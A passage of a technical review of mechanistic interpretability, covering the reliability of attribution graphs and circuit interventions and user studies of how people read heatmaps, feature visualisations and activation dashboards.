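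A skipped step matters to a claim about mechanism even if it never leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still work differently. Correct predictions may be enough for someone who wants to predict behaviour, but someone who wants to know whether a model reasoned in steps or recalled the answer needs the information that the shortcut removes. The obvious remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, but an early attempt with Qwen 3 models made little difference to how activity was spread over the layers.

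### A mechanism that researchers already knew

Another check is to trace a behaviour whose mechanism earlier work has found by other means. GPT-2 Small can complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Researchers had already found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an attempt to recover this mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features.

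The graph for 1711 looked right. For several of its most influential features, the strongest examples involved large or increasing numbers. One of these features promoted endings above about 12 and suppressed lower ones, as a feature that compares numbers with 11 should.

The researchers then varied the starting year across the century. The neurons in the earlier study had promoted different endings as the starting year changed, but this feature promoted nearly the same ones throughout, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. It favours large numbers and doesn't compare them with the starting year, which the researchers could not have learned from the 1711 prompt alone. Another feature did depend on the starting year, but it was active only for years from 6 to 14 and promoted endings up to about 30.

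Goodfire suggests that there may be many such narrow features for different ranges, which could together produce the right comparison even if no single one does. The transcoder would then have split one general mechanism into many local features, each appearing in the graphs for only some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar with 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all 12, so there was no general feature for saying "during". Boxes labeled as saying "during" may therefore contain different features in different graphs.

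The replication therefore supports using a graph to find relevant features, but gives less support to the labels on those features. Repeating the test with other starting years revealed the problem, and it takes little effort compared with training the transcoder.

### Testing the arrows against simpler explanations

Building an attribution graph takes a lot of work, so it should be a better way to choose features than a simpler method. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared the two in *DifFRACT*, which adapts attribution graphs to FLUX.1, a model that generates images. In one experiment, they tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. They changed either the target feature alone, features that the graph connected to it, or the same number of features that were active at the same time. Annotators judged the images without knowing which method had produced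 them.

Changing the features from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen by shared activity. This comparison is better evidence for the arrows than a successful intervention alone, because changing any group of active features might alter an image. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs while exploring and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. Keeping graphs on that basis reduces the risk of reporting only successes, but the examples are still not a random sample of the model's behaviour.

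The transcoder may also be unnecessary. Arora and colleagues traced graphs among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, which avoids a transcoder's reconstruction errors. They tested the graphs on subject-verb agreement, such as "the parents are". The model performed near-perfectly when they kept about 200 neurons and replaced everything else with average values. They then tested the arrows by removing connections, and found that keeping about 100,000 connections preserved over 80% of the behaviour.

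This measures whether the part in the graph is enough to produce the behaviour, which Ameisen and colleagues did not measure. The drawback is that nobody can read a diagram with 100,000 arrows. For a question about state capitals, Arora and colleagues selected 23 of 257 neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups. Changing five of the groups altered the model's most likely answer, but changing the group labelled "state" did not. Their method also fixes the attention pattern, so it would have the same problem with the Aunt Sally example.

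Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested one path against a simpler alternative. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to anticipate the noun. In the graph for the largest model they traced, which has 14 billion parameters, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an".

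Removing the noun features made "an" less likely, and amplifying them in examples that a model had got wrong often corrected it. Amplifying random features had no such benefit. But this doesn't confirm the path, because the "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, without the intermediate features. The researchers amplified the noun features again while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and amplification now hurt about as often as it helped. The intermediate features evidently matter, as the graph had indicated. The evidence applies mainly to "an", since the interventions barely affected sentences that needed the more common "a".

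Rhyming couplets gave a more mixed result. In the graphs for larger models, features for the rhyme at the end of the first line influenced the last word of the second. This alone doesn't show that the model plans the whole second line around its rhyme. Attention was part of the mechanism, so the researchers supplemented the graph with interventions, which showed that features for an approaching line ending make the model attend to the end of the first line.

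When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features with those for a different sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes, so the rhyme features do influence the last word. If the models also planned the earlier words to fit the rhyme, the new second line should have led up to the new rhyme better than the old one did. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both versions and had the model complete them with the new rhyme features still in place. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with either version.

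## Does a successful intervention settle the matter?

An arrow in an attribution graph becomes much more credible when someone changes the original model and the predicted effect appears. But an intervention can miss a real cause, or produce its effect by a route the model doesn't normally use. The result can also depend on how the experimenter makes the change, or fit several contradictory explanations.

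### Components that compensate

Suppose one attention layer adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, a later attention layer adds 1, and the MLPs after them subtract 2, for a total of 3. When a researcher removes the earlier attention layer, the later one adds 3 and the MLPs subtract only 1, so the total is 2. The score has fallen by 1 rather than the expected 4, and a diagram that gave the earlier layer the largest role would seem to be wrong.

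McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed both kinds of compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". To gauge each layer's importance, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's answer, and how far the score dropped when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. The drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more than before. The model's developers had not used dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and might have explained the behaviour.

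Layer 20 compensated only partly for the ablation, but such compensation makes a weak ablation effect poor evidence that a component does nothing. McGrath and colleagues detected it by recording what every later layer contributed before and after the ablation. These measurements don't show whether layer 20 also replaced information that other layers needed, or only restored the score. McGrath and colleagues suggest ablating several components at once to find out.

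### A pathway that is normally dormant

Ablating a whole layer is a blunt intervention, so researchers often patch only one direction in its activations. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if Mary's name comes first in a sentence and −1 if John's does, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary sentence, although changing it would affect later layers. The layer therefore plays no part in the model's answer on ordinary sentences.

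A researcher now copies information from a Mary-first sentence, with activation (1, 0), into a John-first sentence, with activation (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have components of 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, which never happens on an ordinary sentence, and the model may answer as if the names had switched places. The diagonal combines a number that tracks the names with one that can affect the output. Patching either number alone, or replacing the whole activation, would not change the answer.

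In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found such a direction in GPT-2 Small for the task of naming the indirect object. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it in an MLP that earlier researchers had judged unimportant for this task. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

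| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the running total of all layers so far | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

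If the MLP carried the signal about name order, replacing its whole activation should have weakened the preference, but the preference grew slightly. The direction in the running total passes the same checks, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of name order. The MLP might still contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out. The researchers find this unlikely, because their results suggest that similar directions exist in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate.

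### What replaces the removed component

Even when an intervention works as intended, its result depends on which replacement value the experimenter chooses. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt, plus 1 or minus 1 depending on which name comes first, and the correct answer's score changes by the same amount as that output. On a prompt where the output is 6, setting it to zero lowers the score by 6, setting it to its average lowers the score by 1, and copying in the value from a prompt with the names reversed lowers it by 2. All three results are correct, but each measures something different. Setting the output to zero also removes the constant 5, which might serve some unrelated purpose such as grammar, while the other two replacements leave it in place.

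*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six such choices. Besides the replacement value, researchers choose how finely to divide the model, whether to replace components or single connections, and at which words to make the replacements. They also choose whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made the same six choices. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects these choices as well as the circuit.

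The choice of test can greatly change the result. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested sets of connections in two ways. One test kept only the chosen connections. The other kept every connection leaving any component that had at least one chosen connection, as many studies do. For one set in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher on the second test than on the first.

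The strength of the intervention matters too. Asiaee compressed a layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 and checked whether the compressed version agreed with the original after matching swaps of internal values. With one compression method, the two versions agreed 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% when the chance was 50%. Calling the compressed version a "98% faithful" explanation of the original would be accurate only for mild interventions.

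### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even if the intervention is well chosen and the measurement exact, an explanation may still not be identifiable. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error for the chosen questions and scoring, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. More data of the same kind can't make an unidentifiable explanation identifiable.

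*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two ways identifiability fails. One is underspecification, where the evidence fits too many explanations. For example, a flexible probe can fit a few hundred sentences in many ways that would give different predictions for the next sentence. Underspecification mainly affects probes, heatmaps and sparse autoencoders, and researchers can reduce it by allowing only simpler explanations.

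Overdetermination is a property of the network itself, which contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects ablation, circuit discovery and interchange interventions. In the paper's example, a network has an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, researchers set any unit outside it to 0. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all reproduce every output. A preference for simple explanations rules out the circuit with both units, which is the only complete description, and provides no basis for choosing between the other two, because A and B are interchangeable.

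Setting individual units to 1 separates the three. A circuit's prediction can't respond to a change in a unit outside it.

| | Input 1, no change | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Real networks, even very small ones, can have far more candidate explanations. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logic functions and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, a network could have several circuits that made no errors, a circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network under causal tests. These numbers grew dramatically with network size.

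Interchange interventions distinguish between explanations better than ablation does, but when one explanation scores high, an incompatible one may score just as high. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that causal abstraction methods can produce explanations even for random networks. A flexible enough map from the network's activations to an algorithm's variables can do the computation itself, as Arad and colleagues warned about the non-linear extensions of DAS.

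### How much circuits vary

If several circuits fit equally well, small changes to an experiment may determine which one a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects, and choosing a year later than a given one. They used GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

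Even when computed exactly, the effect of a typical single connection on the indirect object task in GPT-2 varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its average. With edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

They then searched for circuits repeatedly with different data. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if two circuits have 100 connections each and share about 72, their overlap is 0.56. The error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

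| What changed | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The sample, redrawn with repeats from the same dataset | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| The dataset, replaced by a new one of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers did not rephrase the agreement prompts, and circuits for that task tended to have high errors. The first row is the most troubling, since changing only the proportions of the same prompts often led to quite different circuits.

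Changing the settings could have a larger effect. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared three connections, yet their errors were 19% and 20%. The indirect object circuits for that model also differed greatly, but all of them gave the wrong output on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weaker evidence about circuits that work.

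Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. They note that their measure counts every connection equally, so the circuits could share a stable core even if their less important parts keep changing.

### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such a core. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They kept the rule the same but varied how common the words were. They ran the ACDC search on five Pythia models under five conditions, four ranges of word frequency and one mixed, and repeated each combination three times, which produced 75 circuits.

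Circuits for words of different frequency overlapped slightly less than circuits for words of the same frequency. This does not show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms, because overlap was also low between repeated searches under the same condition. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit worked about as well on the data from another search as on its own.

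The researchers then started with the core shared by all five conditions and added the connections that appeared under only one. These supposedly specialised connections improved accuracy under the other conditions by 81 to 97% as much as they did under their own. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the measurement was unreliable.

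A control experiment makes this result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. In all six, the same procedure found circuits for the two rules that overlapped little, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small networks built to have them.

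There is less decisive evidence that the models use the same internal representations for rare and common words. Swapping the activation at the final word between prompts changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, regardless of word frequency. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was usually near the end of the network. The activation there may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed even if the models computed the answer differently for rare and common words.

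A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found that circuits with different connections worked under each other's conditions. These results weaken the inference that each different diagram represents a different mechanism. They don't justify confidence in a single diagram, because one search can't distinguish the shared core from connections that another search would replace. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them find. They also leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways for copying. Testing this would require ablating several circuits together.

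### What further tests can rule out

Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed formal hypothesis tests for circuits. Researchers can use such tests to check whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it produces the behaviour on its own, and necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Many published circuits fail a strict version of at least one of these tests.

Each of the 75 copying circuits did better than 100 random circuits with the same number of connections, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or just under 0.01. Removing any of the 75 reduced accuracy to less than half a percent. These results rule out the possibility that any set of connections of that size would work, though random circuits are fairly easy to beat because their connections often don't form a path from input to output. The results also don't single out one circuit, since all 75 passed.

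Richer interventions narrow the set of possible explanations, as in the network with A and B. An explanation that answers every question correctly may fail when researchers add a new question, and an explanation that has already failed stays ruled out even as they add more. Adding questions requires more runs of the model.

Testing predictions on held-out data protects against explanations that fit only the examples used to find them. But new prompts of the same kind would not expose the dormant pathway, because the diagonal patch works on every pair of sentences in the two-number example. A different intervention, replacing the whole activation, does expose it. If the layer carried name order, this replacement should have an effect, but it has none.

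Researchers who test many candidates in turn must also correct for the number of comparisons. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity can combine a Bonferroni correction with its anytime-valid intervals. Researchers may concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to match the original mix of interventions.

Asiaee applied the method to indirect object circuits in GPT-2 Small, measuring how much of the normal behaviour returned when the circuit's activations were copied into a damaged run. A circuit of 13 attention heads recovered an estimated 97%, and 357 runs were enough to certify that the true average was at least 95%. A simpler kind of interval could not certify this in 2,000 runs. But a circuit of only three heads recovered an estimated 96% and was also certified to average at least 95%, after 840 runs. The method measures each circuit's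 score reliably but, as Asiaee states, does not establish which circuit is the mechanism.

### Are these faults of particular experiments?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, replied to the paper on dormant pathways in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and attribute the GPT-2 result to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their direction. They argue that a patch that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, and say they routinely see much higher figures in their own work, such as about 85% in one study. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so a component that halves the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

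Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for dormant pathways would reject correct explanations. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Both sides treat the third number as obviously carrying the signal. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that the patch gives only 1.8 after removing the part of the third number's direction that can't affect the output.

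That figure depends on the length of the vector. The part that remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the unit length the patch formula assumes. Scaled to unit length, it changes the three numbers to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The correct direction passes the check, but so does the misleading one, because with a single output, every direction that has any effect reduces to the same one. The example is therefore not evidence for or against using the check on GPT-2.

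Their stronger, more general point is that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, and that describing the same network with different axes can change which direction looks dormant. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but reply that in GPT-2 such a redescription would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components. The disagreement therefore matters most for claims about location. Patching the direction shifts the model's preference, whatever one calls it, but that doesn't establish that this MLP normally carries the signal.

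The reply holds for many individual failures. A careful interventionist would record compensation in later layers, compare a patched direction with the whole component, repeat an ablation with other replacement values, and reject an interchange accuracy of 4%. But a high accuracy isn't enough if a flexible map can also achieve it on a random network.

The reply is weakest against overdetermination. In the network with A and B, three circuits remain possible even though the ablations are free of error. Another intervention solves the problem there because the experimenter can see the whole network and knows which unit to change. In a large language model, different pathways may matter on different prompts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

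## What do people conclude from explanation figures?

The tests so far compare a figure with the model it describes. Readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from a figure that passes all of them, or be convinced by one that fails. Experiments on readers have measured whether people can predict what a model or one of its parts will do, whether they notice when a model is wrong, and how much they trust it. People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

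### Predicting what a unit responds to

The case for the curve detectors included both synthesised images and photographs that strongly activate a neuron. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested which of the two better helps people predict what activates a unit, using units from the same network. Participants looked at reference images for one unit, then at two new photographs, and chose the one they thought would also strongly activate the unit.

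Ten people took part in the first experiment. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs, and they also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between participants who knew the technique and those who didn't.

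The task was easy by design, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different part of each with a plain square, and asked participants which copy activated the unit more. Supporters of synthesised images had argued that they isolate what causes a unit to fire, whereas a photograph of a dog's eye usually contains the rest of the dog too. If so, synthesised images should help most on this task.

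The experiment compared five groups of 50 crowd workers. They were right 60% of the time without reference images, 67% with synthesised images, and 66 to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference image. Most of the success above chance therefore required no information about the unit. People may have guessed that covering the main object matters more than covering the background. Reference images added about seven percentage points, whichever kind people saw.

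*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is a much larger study of the easier task, with nine image models and more than 1,900 crowd workers. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than the one Borowski and colleagues had used. For two of the models, the researchers then replaced the test photographs that activated a unit most and least with slightly less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthesised images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, so people had learned about only a tiny part of the unit's range.

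These studies are three to six years old. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a repeat of the covered-photograph task with 174 people. A newer way of synthesising images, called MACO, led to better predictions than the method used in the earlier studies, so part of their disappointing result was due to the older method.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the easier task. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. Participants could still see the photographs that activated the unit least and reject whichever answer resembled those.

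Because this baseline differs between models, accounting for it can reverse a comparison. The second model's result is about 26 points above its baseline, compared with 23 points for the first. The first had looked easier to interpret because the 2023 study reported 83% for it and 80% for the second.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They trained SAEs on six image models and showed participants a synthesised image for each feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it fired. Some participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis included 377 people who passed the attention checks.

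The typical click score ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the model, where chance is 50 and a perfect click is 100, so people evidently learn something from these displays. But their confidence was a poor guide to how much they learned. It was highest for DINOv2, a widely used image model that came last both for clicks and for how well different people's descriptions agreed. Average confidence varied only from 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5 across the models, so the results show that confidence hardly changes with understanding more than they show that it rises as understanding falls.

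Neither measure is quite the same as being right about the feature. The researchers scored clicks against a heatmap, which is itself an estimate, although a second heatmap method ranked the models in broadly the same order. Readers can also agree because they share a mistake. Everyone who saw the top examples of the addition feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 would probably have agreed on "sum ends in 5". Asking people whether a feature looks interpretable gives still weaker evidence. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports such ratings from 16 students, who answered yes, maybe or no for each feature, but nobody compared their impressions with a prediction.

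### Predicting and checking a whole model

Most people who look at a heatmap care about the model's answer rather than a single unit. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues had 1,150 people study a classifier's decisions, with or without heatmaps, and then predict its decisions on new images. Heatmaps helped when the classifier was using the background to tell huskies from wolves. On a set of difficult ImageNet photographs, no heatmap method helped. A heatmap marks a place in the image, so it can reveal that a classifier is relying on snow in the background. It is less useful when the classifier relies on the right object but misidentifies it.

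Other studies from the same period asked people to judge the quality of an answer or a model. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 non-experts and 11 experts decide whether to accept a classifier's label. Heatmaps were no more effective than similar images from the training set, and in distinguishing dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* asked people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers, some deliberately defective. Participants relied mainly on the predicted labels and failed to identify the defective models from the heatmaps. This fits the later experiment in which heatmaps didn't help 200 people notice planted signals.

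HIVE, a set of tests by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), addressed the most worrying case, in which an explanation accompanies a wrong prediction. In studies with nearly 1,000 people, explanations tended to make participants believe a prediction whether or not it was correct, and the explanations were too similar for them to tell which predictions were correct. This limitation is serious because people who already know the right answer rarely need to check the explanation.

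*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied graphs of rationales, the arguments that a language model writes in support of an answer. A model turned each argument into a diagram in which boxes are statements and arrows mark support or objection. Unlike an attribution graph, the diagram contains nothing measured inside the model. It can help people check an argument, but it isn't evidence about how the model reached its answer.

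Each of the 204 participants solved 15 puzzles, either verbal or visual. They gave a first answer, read a rationale as text or as a graph, and could then change their answer. Both formats contained the same statements. In five of the puzzles, the rationale argued for a wrong answer. The table shows the effect of seeing a graph instead of text.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
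| Followed a wrong rationale | 14 points less often | No clear difference |
| Rejected a wrong rationale and chose the right answer | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Rejected a correct rationale | No clear difference | 19 points more often |
| Average satisfaction rating | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

In both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions, so a team that chose a format by user preference would have chosen the worse one each time. On verbal puzzles, the graph exposed gaps in the argument, but participants found it harder work, and it helped only on the difficult questions. On visual puzzles, the graph was engaging, but it replaced the shapes people needed to see with statements about them.

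### Why rated trust is not accuracy

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient heatmaps from three versions of an image classifier. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and the third added a step that smooths the network's internal activations. The students did not know which version produced each map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

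| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clothing images | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness of heatmaps, clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness of heatmaps, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Rating for sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Rating for trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

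The students trusted the most accurate version least. The faithfulness scores, which measure the damage from removing the highest-scoring pixels, differed only slightly, but the trust ratings rose by about a point. In their comments, the students called the ordinary network's maps too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better, which may explain the ratings. Guided backpropagation also produces crisp outlines of objects, even for networks with random weights.

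Someone worried about deliberate attacks would be right to share the students' preference, because adversarially trained networks are much harder to fool. On clothing images altered to cause errors, the adversarially trained version was 67.7% accurate and the ordinary one 9.5%. But the students had only the heatmaps to go on, and nobody tested whether they could tell correct classifications from incorrect ones. Their ratings are evidence that smoothing makes heatmaps more appealing to people with some expertise, which is also how Bhusal and colleagues describe them.

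Lower trust is sometimes the correct result. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 818 non-experts, who used six kinds of plot to understand decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The participants answered factual questions about the decision, such as which detail of the application mattered most, and rated how biased the model seemed and how much they trusted it. The plots people understood best led to the lowest trust, largely because people noticed that the models were biased.

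The researchers then varied the model and the plots separately. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Redesigning the plot to make the bias less noticeable raised trust by 0.19 standard deviations, even though the model was as biased as before. Anyone who sees only that trust went up can't tell whether the model or the plot changed.

Professionals also trust figures too readily. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using common interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. Many took the plots as a sign that a model was sound, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The study is older and covers models for tabular data, but its findings resemble those of the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which practitioners found explanations helpful without knowing how to check them.

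Two recent experiments gave ordinary users a display based on a language model's activations. The first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. One group saw a circular chart of personality traits predicted from the model's activations, such as empathy and sycophancy, and the other saw only definitions of the traits. The chart increased trust in the chatbot but didn't change how people revised their instructions. It also presented all its scores the same way, though some were much less reliable. In the researchers' check, the activations accounted for up to 90% of the variation in some traits but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

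The second experiment measured how well people judged a chatbot, as well as their trust in it. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people predicted six of a chatbot's traits, talked to it for ten minutes, and then rated how it had behaved. Some saw no chart, some saw a fixed chart, and some saw one that changed after every message. Both charts improved people's ratings and reduced their overconfidence, and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one.

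However, the experiment counted a rating as accurate if it agreed with the scores behind the chart. Suppose the activations give a chatbot a toxicity score of 0.6, but everything it writes is polite and a careful reader would say 0.1. A participant who copies the chart has no error, and one who judges the conversation has an error of 0.5. The researchers had checked beforehand that the scores followed the level of each trait requested in a prompt, so the chart probably carried real information. But some of the improvement may only mean that people can read a chart. The researchers could have tested this by showing another group a false chart. If that group had followed the false scores as readily, the experiment would have measured whether people follow the chart rather than whether they understand the chatbot.

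### Do pictures persuade in themselves?

People may misplace their trust because they find any scientific-looking picture convincing. The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. McCabe and Castel (2008) found that people rated the scientific reasoning in short articles about brain research more highly when the articles included a brain image rather than a bar chart or no picture. The finding was widely cited as a warning about brain scans in courtrooms and the press.

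Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Their results, combined with the original data, showed that a brain image had little or no influence on how convincing people found the article.

This is a reason to doubt that heatmaps and graphs persuade people simply because they are pictures. The *Graphionale* results add to that doubt, since turning the same statements into a graph made people less satisfied on one kind of puzzle and more satisfied on the other. But the replications don't show that explanation figures are harmless. Readers can ignore a brain image beside an article because it adds almost nothing to the argument, whereas a heatmap that outlines a dog appears to answer their question of whether the classifier detected the dog. The graduate students' preference for maps that match the object and the HIVE participants' belief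 in explanations of wrong predictions are easier to explain by what the figures seemed to confirm than by a general attraction to pictures.

### The missing trial for dashboards and attribution graphs

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of people reading attribution graphs or feature dashboards for language models. The closest is a small pilot in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026). Their tool, SAEfarer, shows the features of an SAE trained on a text classifier and how each one relates to the classifier's predictions and errors. Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs spent half an hour exploring a news article classifier, then gave their opinions in interviews.

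The students liked the tool, but some of their complaints apply to dashboards in general. They wanted to see whole articles, because the short snippets sometimes didn't contain enough to work out what a feature represented. The tool also has a text box where users can test whether a feature fires on their own text. When students copied an example snippet into it, the activations could differ from those shown, because words outside the snippet had affected the original activations. Kerrigan and colleagues concluded that users need better ways to test their own understanding. The pilot had no comparison group and no predictions to score, so it can't show whether the dashboards improved anyone's understanding of the classifier.

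Other experiments come close, but in Anthropic's test with similar-looking features, a language model read the dashboards, and the teams that looked for a hidden objective had other evidence besides SAE features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features in attribution graphs into labelled boxes. By automated measures, these boxes were as interpretable as those made by human annotators. They then annotated 1,000 graphs this way and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. Such methods could soon produce far more graphs than people can yet read reliably.

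A suitable trial would ask readers to predict interventions. The researchers would first collect prompts for which they had drawn an attribution graph, changed a group of features in the original model and recorded its new answer. They would have to keep the cases in which the graph turned out to be misleading. Readers would then see the prompt, the model's normal answer and a description of the change, predict the new answer and state their confidence. They would be divided at random into three groups:

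- The first group sees the true graph.
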